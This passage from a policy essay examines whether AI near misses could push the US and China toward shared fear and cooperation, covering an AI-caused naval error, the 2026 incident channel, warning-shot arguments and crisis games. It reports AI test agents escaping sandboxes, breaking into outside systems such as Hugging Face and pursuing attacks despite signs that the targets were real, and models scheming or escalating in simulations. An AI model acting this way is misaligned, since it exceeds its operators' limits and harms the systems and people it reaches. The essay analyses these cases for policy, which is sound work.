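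The incident was a military error, not a loss of control. The chatbot did what the analyst asked but got the answer wrong, and people stopped the operation as soon as they noticed the mistake. For several months the incident was also known only privately, like Petrov's alarm in 1983. Some American officials knew how close their forces had come to boarding the ship, but the Chinese government may have known nothing about it.

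People could draw either of the two usual lessons from this near miss. An American commander could be reassured that human review had worked, while a more worried officer could ask why nobody checked the report before aircraft took off and how many similar reports were in circulation. Schuler, citing CNN, writes that the American military and intelligence agencies had no single standard for verifying information produced with AI.

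### Models that left their tests

The other incidents of 2026 happened inside AI companies. Developers test how well their models can attack computer systems by having them attack simulated targets, and several models got into real systems during these tests.

OpenAI's intrusion into Australia's healthcare system in June reached non-public parts of a statistics service, but the company found no evidence of access to individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A larger incident followed between 8 and 13 July. According to Huxiu, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents coordinated, and some 700 of them escaped their test environment onto the internet. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and obtained private data.

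Anthropic disclosed four more cases between 30 July and 9 September. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told its Claude models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered other companies' systems during tests, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

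These cases are closer to loss of control than the ship was, because the systems did things their operators had not intended. It is harder to judge whether the operators could have stopped them. OpenAI's July incident is the most worrying in this respect because it went on for days. In Anthropic's cases, the models had instructions to attack something, and the company's mistake put real targets within their reach. Those cases are therefore weak evidence that a model would break out on its own initiative, but better evidence that a model may continue an attack when it has reason to think the damage is real.

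Later in September another OpenAI research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The company has since trained its frontier models without live internet access, and it can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

OpenAI's response counts against the most pessimistic version of the luck view. The company did not treat the escape as proof that its safeguards worked, and it gave up eleven days of work on its best models in the middle of a race. But this was the company's third known incident in four months. The bigger change came after others could see that something was wrong, as with the American bomber patrols that ended after the crash in Greenland.

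The incidents were also much more visible than the ship had been. Chinese and American officials could read the same disclosures within days, so in principle they had the common knowledge that a confidential report cannot provide. However, none of the outside systems in the accounts above belonged to a Chinese organisation, and all the models were American, so officials in Beijing could see the incidents as other people's carelessness.

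The American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, drew a similar conclusion. In an interview reported in The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, he said that OpenAI's management, not a swarm of agents, was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in, and that the laboratories were free to slow down whenever they liked. Holding managers responsible may be good policy, since it gives them a reason to be careful. But an official who thinks bad management caused the incident has less reason to see it as a hazard that China shares.

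### The New York talks

By July the US and Chinese governments were already planning to hold talks on AI before Xi's visit to Washington, according to a Reuters report of 21 July cited in the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). These would be the two governments' first talks on AI under Trump.

American and Chinese trade negotiators took charge of the AI talks. Analysts at Fudan University thought this was practical because the trade teams had the most regular and stable contact, but expected it to pull the talks towards trade questions such as export controls. Bessent led for the United States and Vice-Premier He Lifeng for China, and neither runs armed forces or an agency that would investigate a runaway model.

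A few days before the meeting, Bessent said he was willing to discuss how to avoid shared risks. He expected to cover both models with published weights (the numbers that make a model work) and models with secret weights. That same week, China's foreign ministry rejected American AI companies' calls to slow down and warned the companies not to spread panic, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. The Trump administration had also publicly rejected those calls, though for different reasons.

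The United States and China had also just quarrelled over how Chinese companies built their models. On 8 September, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training their own on those models' answers, a method known as distillation. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns. Lim and Kok report that Beijing called the accusation "groundless".

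Bessent and He met at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York on 20 September, two days after CNN published the ship story. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. According to Huxiu, the American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said that controls on selling advanced chips to China had not been on the agenda. This kept the most contentious subject out of the talks. Diplomats made a similar choice in 1986, when they made reporting nuclear weapons accidents voluntary so that they could agree on reporting reactor accidents.

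### One channel in two wordings

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September, and both governments published accounts of the visit on the 26th. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the two governments agreed to set up "a communication channel for AI-related incidents" and a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November.

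The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", as quoted by Lonergan. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, not only systems more capable than people. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese government kept writing "AI". When reporters asked about the new name, China's foreign ministry said that it respected the American wording, which, as Huxiu observes, is not the same as adopting it.

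The two texts match closely apart from the name. That was an improvement on May, when only the Chinese had announced a dialogue. But officials gave different impressions of how firm the channel was. Bessent spoke of an emergency line that both sides had agreed to, while Secretary of State Marco Rubio called it conceptual. Before the joint announcement, China's foreign ministry referred questions about the line to the responsible department, and its commerce ministry confirmed only that the two sides had held a first formal dialogue on AI.

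Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University in Beijing told Lim and Kok that the incident channel could become the first American–Chinese mechanism specifically for managing AI crises. He thought the two countries only needed to acknowledge "the existence of shared vulnerabilities" and didn't have to trust each other first. Washington and Moscow set up their 1963 hotline on a similar basis.

ABC News reported that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If American troops had boarded the Chinese ship, officers would probably have needed that military link more urgently than the AI channel, which is run by finance and trade officials. The AI channel might have been better suited to a later inquiry into what the chatbot had done. Nobody has said publicly which of the two would handle an incident that began with an AI error and led to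 an armed boarding.

### What an alert would require

By 17 November the two governments had still not said what would count as a reportable incident, who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert, according to EconoTimes.

The threshold is the hardest of the three to settle. Huxiu summarises American press reports suggesting that the channel would cover incidents that might seriously threaten national security, such as out-of-control AI systems that do damage, attacks on critical infrastructure, and incidents involving nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. But it is unclear from the public texts whether the two governments would judge seriousness separately or together. Huxiu's commentator argues that Beijing will not let Washington write the definition alone, comparing a line with a one-sided threshold to a rope that the other party could pull at any time.

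A government that decides alone when to warn its rival will probably send too few warnings. In an invented example, an American AI system breaks into a Chinese company's network. If Washington tells Beijing, it will certainly lose 2 units, through embarrassment and the secrets it reveals. If it stays silent, there is a 3% chance that Beijing discovers the intrusion, takes it for an attack and retaliates, and each country loses 50 units. Washington's own expected loss from silence is 1.5 units (0.03 × 50), less than the 2 it would lose by warning, so it says nothing. But the two countries' combined expected loss from silence is 3 units, so together they would be better off with the warning. An agreed threshold would commit each government to sending some warnings that it would rather not send.

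Staffing matters because a warning about AI would come first from a company. A government may not know that a model has escaped until its developer reports it, whereas a Soviet general could learn from his own satellites that something had gone wrong. Australia disclosed the June intrusion only in September. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, told Lim and Kok that private companies were a key element missing from the arrangement.

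What should happen after an alert is equally unclear. The recipient might want to inspect its own networks, ask technical questions or demand that the developer turn the system off. Without agreed duties, it could also use the warning to demand compensation or publicise the other side's failure. EconoTimes cites an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in which Christopher LaRoche warned that, without shared criteria and a common understanding of how to respond, one side could misread a technical event as an attack. Even a well-designed line needs someone to answer it, and Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

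### The exchange due in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two sides would use the next round to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement listed neither subject.

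Neither government appears to have reported a separate session of the AI dialogue in November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders, and AI came up. Officials may have held a session without announcing it, or the leaders' conversation may have taken its place.

The two accounts of that conversation differ. According to AsiaOne, Bessent said the next day that the presidents had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and called this very important. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi urges both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua presents this as Xi's view and reports no agreement about military decisions, though it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations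 as a whole.

If Bessent's account is accurate, the two presidents substantially extended the promise of November 2024, from nuclear weapons to military decisions in general. But his wording changed within one interview, from "any" military decisions to "major military actions" and then to launching a "major military operation". Under the last wording, a commander could still let a drone choose its own targets once a human had approved the operation.

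The human-control promise would not have prevented the ship incident either. People were involved at every stage, from the analyst who questioned the chatbot to the officers who sent up the aircraft, but they had no reliable way to tell that the report was wrong.

At Shenzhen, neither the presidents nor their officials announced a threshold or staff for the incident channel. The leaders' next chance was the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

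### Why September?

Neither government has linked the ship to the channel, as Huxiu acknowledges when it lists the three dates that could lead people to connect them. CNN published its story on 18 September, Bessent proposed an alert system on the 20th and both governments announced a channel on the 26th.

The timing suggests that the story did not cause the talks. The leaders had discussed a dialogue in May, officials were planning the September meeting by July, and Bessent had spoken of shared risks the day before the story appeared. Ruhl had already argued for an AI incidents hotline in 2024.

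The coincidence of dates is also less striking because there were so many incidents that summer. If serious AI incidents became public at random, once every ten days on average (a rough guess), the chance of at least one in the eight days between 18 and 26 September would be about 55% (1 − e^−0.8). An alarming story was therefore more likely than not to appear just before the summit, whatever the officials were planning.

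The incident could still have mattered in private. Some American officials knew about it from the spring, and one of them may have argued for a line to Beijing because of it. If so, Bessent's later statements don't show it. He told CNBC that he wanted the two sides to agree on the main AI risks, and gave runaway agents and non-state actors as examples. He did not mention false intelligence or military accidents.

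His examples fit the laboratory incidents better. The Hugging Face break-in happened shortly before the reports of planned talks in July, and he discussed it in the same interview in which he described the line. It is therefore reasonable to think these incidents affected what the channel was for, though they cannot explain the May agreement. Alarm over Mythos came early enough to have influenced that agreement, but timing is the only evidence that it did.

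Both governments also had ordinary reasons to reach an agreement. They were extending a trade truce, and a channel that required no concessions was an easy achievement to announce at a state visit. For China, it also offered American recognition as an equal. Bessent had described the parties as "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world".

The window view therefore explains the channel better than the competing explanations do. Somebody had already prepared the idea, a summit set the date, and the text had so little detail that officials could finish it within a week. The two sides agreed to create a channel they had not yet described, whereas the 1963 hotline agreement came with detailed instructions for machines and cables. The incidents may have made an AI channel seem more useful than some other gesture.

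The fear view predicted talks and statements without serious limits, and this is what happened. It survives this test mainly because it predicted so little. A stronger version, that rivals never cooperate at all without a crisis, fails. The channel would also be hard to classify in the earlier count of cases, because its category depends on when the period starts. It would count as a success for near misses if the period started with the ship incident, and as a success without a crisis if it started with the May summit.

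### Three dangers under one name

Whether the two governments fear the same thing depends on which danger they mean. "AI risk" in their statements covers at least three.

| Danger | Events of 2026 | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Alarm over Mythos | Bessent names non-state actors, and "dangerous" Chinese models in cyberattacks | Both countries should prevent AI's "misuse and abuse" |
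| Military error | The Chinese ship | Humans should take part in military decisions | A 2021 position paper on miscalculation and escalation |
| Loss of control | Laboratory models in real outside systems | Bessent names runaway agents | Xi wants AI always under human control |

Washington and Beijing come closest to a shared fear over misuse by third parties. Criminals and terrorists could use a powerful model against either country, and neither government would have to admit a fault of its own to discuss them. The fear is no longer shared when each suspects the other of the misuse. As Schuler notes, Anthropic said in September that an actor linked to Iran had used Claude to collect information on American naval forces. The two governments might not see that as the same threat.

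The American and Chinese governments' stated positions on military error are similar and predate the ship incident. In the position paper that Lonergan quotes, the Chinese government warned that military AI could deepen "strategic miscalculation" and damage strategic stability. Each government can also imagine either making the next mistake or being harmed by it, which helped the American and Soviet navies reach an agreement in 1972. But China has not acknowledged the ship incident, so the two governments have not publicly agreed that AI caused a dangerous error between them.

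Loss of control is the hardest to assess. Lonergan points out that Beijing considers AI's dangers to the regime and the Communist Party as well as to international security. For a Party official, "human control" may therefore include control over what a chatbot tells Chinese citizens about politics, while an American official may mean a commander's authority over a drone. Both could use the phrase without thinking of a model that acts outside human control.

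### Fear that is stated and fear that is believed

The best evidence that some people in China's leadership fear losing control of AI is an essay published in November in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026) warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to LessWrong's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026).

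The essay resembles the 1984 article in which a Soviet colonel told military readers how realistic NATO's exercises had become. *Qiushi* is written mainly for Party officials, so the warning is less likely to be a ploy to slow American companies. But foreigners read the journal too, and its essays do not commit the government to anything. Two months earlier, the foreign ministry had told American companies not to spread panic about much the same danger. Chinese officials may have become more worried in between, or they may have objected to the companies' proposed slowdown rather than the fear behind it.

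Trump's position also shifted. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). Later that month he agreed to the incident channel but said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In early November he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On 19 November, the day he met Xi, he said AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

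Trump went from denying the danger to accepting the need to manage it, as long as doing so did not make the United States lose its lead. That falls short of the fear Kennedy and Khrushchev expressed in their letters. Bessent has sounded more concerned than Trump, but Chinese officials trying to predict what Washington will do have to give more weight to the president.

Actions would be better evidence than any of these statements. In 1962 both leaders made concessions, and in 1984 Casey took Soviet fear more seriously because the Soviet army had kept its trucks instead of sending them to help with the harvest. Neither Washington nor Beijing has publicly given up anything comparable because of AI risk. OpenAI did give something up when it paused its training, but that was a private company's decision, and Beijing could learn little from it about how the American government would behave.

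Meanwhile, the competition became harsher. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the American Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) described the two leaders as friendly but their disputes over chips as unresolved. Analysts told the Singaporean broadcaster CNA afterwards that the new restrictions would test a fragile détente (*Warm embrace, fragile truce*, 2026).

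Each side can also attribute the other's concern to something other than fear of AI. In July, Chinese state media and commentators argued that Washington had asked for talks because it feared losing the race (Asia Times, 2026). Bessent praised the Shenzhen agreement on human control, but in the same interview he said the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. A listener in Beijing could reasonably conclude that he feared China's AI more than losing control of America's.

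## Whether an AI near miss could do the same work, and what could replace it

By December 2026 the United States and China had agreed on a channel for AI incidents, but neither government had good reason to believe that the other feared losing control of AI. A more alarming incident might change that. In the clearest past successes, both sides saw the event, survived it, blamed it partly on a shared hazard, and already had a proposal. An AI incident could easily meet some of these conditions but not others.

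### Four possible incidents

| Incident | Would both sides see it? | What would they blame? | Would they survive? | Is a remedy ready? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An AI system escapes from one company's computers and the company stops it | Only if the company reports it | The company | Yes | Partly |
| An AI error brings two militaries close to fighting | Probably, if their forces meet | Each other at first | Probably | Mostly |
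| AI agents damage one country's infrastructure and it suspects its rival | They would see the damage but not the cause | Each other | Uncertain | Barely |
| An AI system spreads too fast for anyone to stop | Yes, but too late | Perhaps the hazard itself | Perhaps not | No |

AI systems had already escaped from company computers several times by the autumn of 2026, and both governments could dismiss the escapes as carelessness. A comment on the essay *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* quotes the writer Gwern on the erratic behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Gwern argued that a "warning shot" is a conclusion rather than an observation, because what alarms one person looks to another like an "easily patched minor bug". An escape from a Chinese laboratory might do more to create shared fear than another American one, because each government could then imagine itself in the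 other's position, as the American and Soviet navies could in 1972.

Military errors have the most readily available remedy. An American government commission proposed an agreement on incidents with autonomous systems, modelled on the 1972 naval agreement. Ruhl notes that Zhou Bo, a senior Chinese colonel, has also recommended the naval agreement as a model. The telephone link between the two militaries has reportedly calmed one scare. In 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared an attack, and General Mark Milley is said to have promised his counterpart that he would call before any attack.

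American and Chinese AI models have both shown a fault that could cause a military error. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, describes their tests of models on foreign policy crises. China's Qwen2 chose the escalatory option almost 45% of the time, and the American models Llama 3.1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro were about as escalatory. Developers have since replaced all three, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they give each government a reason to worry about its own models as well as its rival's. A scare caused by this fault would probably lead leaders to demand better checks on AI advice, but it would give them less reason to fear a system that escapes its operators.

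A cyber incident could frighten both the US and Chinese governments and still drive them apart. In AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026), experts from both countries warned that an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network could leave leaders only minutes to decide whether the other side had attacked. At a meeting described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist pointed out that slow human diplomacy can itself calm a crisis, and leaders with only minutes would lose that benefit. Xiao Qian writes in a Tsinghua University collection, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), that governments may increasingly mistake a system's failure for hostile intent.

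The public would probably blame the rival too. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a 2026 essay, argues that if an adversary used AI against infrastructure during a wider confrontation, people would be angry at the adversary and have little energy left to think about AI. It also points out that public alarm may not match an attack's technical seriousness. The 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline never touched the pipeline's controls, but it caused petrol queues and panic buying. In 2015, hackers cut power to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security field remember it.

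A failure too fast to stop would leave little time to learn from it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that the ability to detect and confirm an incident depends on its speed, and recommends planning a response that works even when detection is poor. The options it cites from earlier research include shutting down the internet and disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, which a nuclear explosion above the atmosphere can produce. Both would hurt countries that had nothing to do with the failure, and the pulse could look like the start of a nuclear attack. A government that wanted such an option would need to discuss it with its rivals beforehand.

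### The case that no usable warning will come

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017) begins with a 1968 experiment in which Bibb Latané and John Darley had eight groups of three students fill in questionnaires while smoke slowly filled the room. Five groups reported nothing. Students tested alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time.

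Yudkowsky argued that a fire alarm helps more by creating common knowledge, so that people can leave without looking foolish, than by proving there is a fire. He thought no event would do this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual task people can. Even the people closest to a technology may not see it coming. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, but he and his brother flew in 1903.

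AI systems have since deceived their testers and broken into outside computers, so the later version of the argument is about how people interpret such signs. On the website of If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares write that the signs so far have taken the least worrying form, appearing only some of the time and in contrived tests. People may treat each slightly more competent attempt as nothing new until one succeeds. A system a tenth of the way to superintelligence will not destroy a tenth of the planet, so the damage need not grow in proportion to the danger.

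They also doubt that AI developers could learn enough from an accident. After a fire killed the three astronauts of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA's engineers traced its probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and found that pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. By contrast, AI developers usually retrain a misbehaving model until the behaviour becomes rare, without knowing exactly what caused it.

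*Warning shots for AI existential risk* makes this pessimism more specific by listing eight conditions an event must meet to prompt an adequate response. The event must be likely, come early enough for people to respond, and be visceral, sudden and unexpected. People must attribute it to AI and turn against further AI development rather than demand more of it, and a policy response must be ready. After considering pandemics, military uses and cyberattacks, the essay concludes that quite plausibly no event will lead to an adequate response.

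A list of eight conditions can make failure look more certain than it is. Suppose an event has happened, which meets one condition, and it has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the other seven. Its chance of meeting all seven is 0.8⁷, or 21%. If ten such events happened independently, the chance that at least one met all seven would be about 90%. But if people grew used to AI incidents, so that each event had only half the previous one's chance, ten events would give about 36%, and more would add almost nothing. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether people pay less attention as incidents repeat.

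### The reply that small failures come first

Some writers expect AI failures of many sizes before a fatal one. Developers replace their models often, so a model with dangerous aims might have to act before it was ready or lose its chance. AI abilities are also uneven, so a system could be excellent at breaking into computers but bad at judging when its operators would notice, and make a clumsy attempt they could stop.

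The incidents of 2026 support this reply. *Warning shots*, an essay on the blog The Real AI, calls the Hugging Face break-in a less harmful warning shot and says concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of the year. It argues that nobody has to die before politicians act, because they will act once they understand that a single AI incident could kill them too. It points out that governments understood what nuclear weapons could do before any had exploded.

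That comparison also supports the pessimists, since understanding the bomb did not stop either superpower from building it.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), three researchers propose a five-level severity scale for loss of control that could make small failures more informative. They expect loss of control to come gradually, and the levels are meant to help policymakers decide when to intervene. Operators may start to lose the ability to reverse the situation between levels three and four. If both governments adopted the scale, a move from level two to level three could alarm them without a disaster. But the scale only helps if someone measures honestly, and the researchers also fear that people might lose control too gradually to notice.

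Small AI failures have come first so far, which weakens the version of Yudkowsky's argument in which there is no warning. His claim about common knowledge has held up better, since American and Chinese officials have read about the same incidents without drawing the same conclusion.

### How a near miss could make things worse

A company that has had a near miss may hide it, to protect its reputation or to avoid regulation. *Warning shots for AI existential risk* gives the example of a model that helped someone make a pathogen. The evidence might exist only in the company's records, if it had kept them, and the company might prefer not to look. A government has a further reason for secrecy, because its rival could learn what a system can do from an account of how it escaped.

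A near miss could also speed up the race. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* uses the 1957 launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik as an example of a shock that changes institutions. The launch led the United States to spend more on missiles and science. Military AI could provoke the same reaction. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with cutting its losses of soldiers by up to 30%, and a public that hears this is more likely to demand robots than to fear them. In the earlier payoff example, an incident that showed AI's power could raise the reward for racing as well as the fear of disaster.

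Some writers argue that racing is a mistake in any case. *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint on the most advanced AI is already the rational choice for each country. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that each nation's sprint for advantage guarantees "collective vulnerability". If they are right, a near miss would only have to make both governments recognize their own interests. But a government that disagreed could take the same incident as proof that AI was close to being decisive, and race faster.

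A rival might even consider attacking. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), which sets out how an American government-led project might be run safely, recommends preparing for a nuclear-armed adversary that threatens strikes because it thinks the project is close to a decisive advantage. An AI escape that revealed unexpected abilities could lead a rival to think this.

Finally, people who want regulation may start to want an incident. *Warning shots* reports that many people have told its author they hope for one, and calls this grim. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* rejects the hope on moral grounds and argues that disasters don't produce policy by themselves. The hope is also a practical problem, because people who want an incident have a motive to exaggerate ambiguous ones, and Chinese officials already suspect that American warnings are self-serving. If anyone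 staged an incident and the deception came out, officials in both countries would find it easier to dismiss a real one.

### Proud Prophet

In June 1983, five months before Able Archer, the Pentagon began a secret nuclear war game called Proud Prophet. The idea came from Thomas Schelling, who had written in 1960 about how accidents could lead to war. War Room's *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a 2026 article by the former Pentagon official Frank Jones, recounts that Schelling wanted to hold such a game under Kennedy, but Robert McNamara opposed it. In November 1981 Schelling proposed it again, this time to Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, and the country's top military officer, General David Jones. Both officials would take part in the game, which would test American war plans under the stress of a crisis.

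Preparations took a year and a half. The game began on 13 June and ran around the clock for 12 days over seven weeks. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA, the State Department and other agencies took part. American officials and analysts played the Soviet side, using Soviet war plans as American experts understood them. The other team used NATO's actual doctrine and a modified version of the American plan for nuclear war. Weinberger and General John Vessey, who had replaced Jones, made the final decisions through stand-ins. Weinberger worried that players would behave differently if they knew the two men were involved, or that news of the game would reach Moscow.

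The imaginary war began with a Soviet biological attack on Bonn, the West German capital. NATO took four days to work out who was responsible. Warsaw Pact forces then invaded and used chemical weapons against NATO's air bases. When they started to break through, Weinberger ordered a limited strike with low-yield nuclear artillery shells. The Soviet team responded with similar weapons, and both sides moved on to larger ones that wrecked ports and bridges across Europe.

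The two teams had a hotline and used it to explain what they were doing, but neither trusted the other. They then struck military bases with strategic nuclear weapons, and the strikes also hit cities. Western Europe and Poland were in ruins by the time Weinberger followed NATO doctrine to its last stage, a massive nuclear attack. The imaginary war killed half a billion people, although neither side's leaders had wanted a nuclear war.

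Paul Bracken, who recorded the game as it went on, says it changed Weinberger's and Vessey's minds. They threw out many strategic ideas as irresponsible or beyond American capabilities, including the early use of nuclear weapons and launching missiles on warning of an attack. They also learned not to assume that Moscow would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike. This would have been a large change for Weinberger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Protracted Nuclear War*, he had signed defence guidance in March 1982 that embraced "protracted nuclear war".

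The evidence for these effects is thin. The Pentagon has released its report on the game, but heavily redacted and without the findings. Most of the story comes from Bracken and from Phillip Karber, who helped create and run the game, and both have reason to remember it as important. War Room names no order or war plan that changed as a result. The Soviet team was American, so its refusal to stop fighting shows only what American experts expected Soviet leaders to do. In April 1982, more than a year before the game, Reagan had already said that nobody could win a nuclear war.

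If Proud Prophet did make Weinberger more cautious, it gave him only a private conviction. The Soviet government did not take part in the game and was not supposed to know about it. When Soviet crews armed their aircraft that November, nothing Weinberger had learned that summer could have reassured their commanders.

### AI crisis games

Researchers now run much shorter games about AI. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of RAND's "Robot Insurgency", in which players act as the president's senior security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on robots, vehicles, and power and water systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later, the players learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out and are spreading through computer systems around the world.

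The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If they blamed China, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt a Chinese move elsewhere, perhaps in the Taiwan Strait. If they blamed a rogue AI, they wanted China to help lock down networks quickly. They thought the United States could hardly mobilise against China and ask for its help at the same time. Some steps made sense in either case, such as protecting military communications and isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised. Players also said the government had no detailed plan for finding and shutting down infected systems.

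The four groups included serving officials and former deputy secretaries, so their difficulty in choosing deserves attention. A real crisis might be harder than the game, in which the organisers told the players after a week who had done it, and the players could believe them. Washington might conclude that an AI had acted alone while Beijing suspected a cover story, or the other way round.

Girven, also of RAND, reports that its researchers ran 52 games across nine AI scenarios in about a year, with more than 1,400 hours of play. If 300 people each played eight hours a day for the 12 days of Proud Prophet, that game took 28,800 hours, about twenty times as many. Short games can reach more people, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of sessions so far. It is unclear whether a two-hour game can change a senior official's mind as twelve days of Proud Prophet reportedly changed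 Weinberger's.

Other governments have also taken part in table-top exercises. In *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) had senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France play cabinet members whose government had backed an AI model that criminals then used for cyberattacks. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios*, based on a 2025 exercise with the Canadian prime minister's department, urges governments to start assessing the most difficult scenarios immediately.

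*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) cast AI models as leaders in simulated nuclear crises. Claude managed escalation somewhat as a sophisticated human leader might, GPT tended towards wishful thinking, and Gemini schemed. The paper stresses that researchers must first establish where the models do and do not reason like people. Even a well-calibrated simulation could not replace a crisis as a source of shared fear, because no official would have to make the decisions and live with the result.

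These games can convince only their players, and none of them brought American and Chinese officials together. A joint game could create common knowledge, since each side would see the other's alarm and hear its reasons. Officials might hide their real plans, but they would have less to hide if the runaway system belonged to a fictional third country, as in one of Ruhl's examples. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since 2019, so experts who could design such a game already know each other.

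### Demonstrations, joint inquiries and ready drafts

A demonstration could show both governments a dangerous ability before it caused an accident. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) asks how researchers could create controlled scenarios that serve as convincing warning shots. The most obvious difficulty is that each government might distrust the other side's demonstration. If an American company showed Chinese officials a model trying to escape, the officials could suspect that the company had trained it to do so or had given it no other choice. Each government would have better evidence if its own scientists designed the test and ran it on a model from their own country.

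Such tests need not reveal many secrets. CSIS suggests that both countries test whether military AI tends to escalate conflicts, without sharing source code or model weights. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* goes further and recommends that, if the United States paused because of imminent danger, it should tell China, offer evidence that China could verify and begin work on a treaty. Like the concessions of 1962, a pause would be evidence of fear because it would mean giving up something valuable. Unlike a secret briefing in each capital, a demonstration could create common knowledge if the officials watching were senior enough and reacted in front of each other.

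After an incident, a joint inquiry could establish a cause that both governments accept. A denial alone is weak evidence. Suppose American officials think there is a 50% chance that Beijing ordered a cyberattack, and Beijing denies it over the new incident channel. If an innocent government would always deny it and a guilty one would deny it 90% of the time, the denial lowers that probability only to 47%. If Beijing also opens the relevant computer records, which we assume an innocent government would do 60% of the time and a guilty one 10%, the probability falls to 13%.

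If Beijing refuses to open its records, suspicion rises to 67%, even though an innocent government would refuse 40% of the time to protect its secrets. The two governments could reduce this problem by agreeing in advance which records they would open and who would examine them. Refusal would then be a clearer sign of guilt, and an innocent government would have less to fear from opening its records.

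Agreements drafted in advance would mostly show each government what the other was willing to do. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) tests possible thresholds for an international response against real incidents, and draws on other industries' rules for reporting near misses and grouping incidents that share a cause. The US–China incident channel still lacks criteria much like these. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* pairs an American and a Chinese author on acceptable uses of AI in national security, which at least shows each side what the other's experts can accept. Drafting makes a later agreement quicker, but it doesn't frighten anyone, and a government can negotiate a text just to look responsible.

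| Substitute | What it can create | What common knowledge would require |
|---|---|---|
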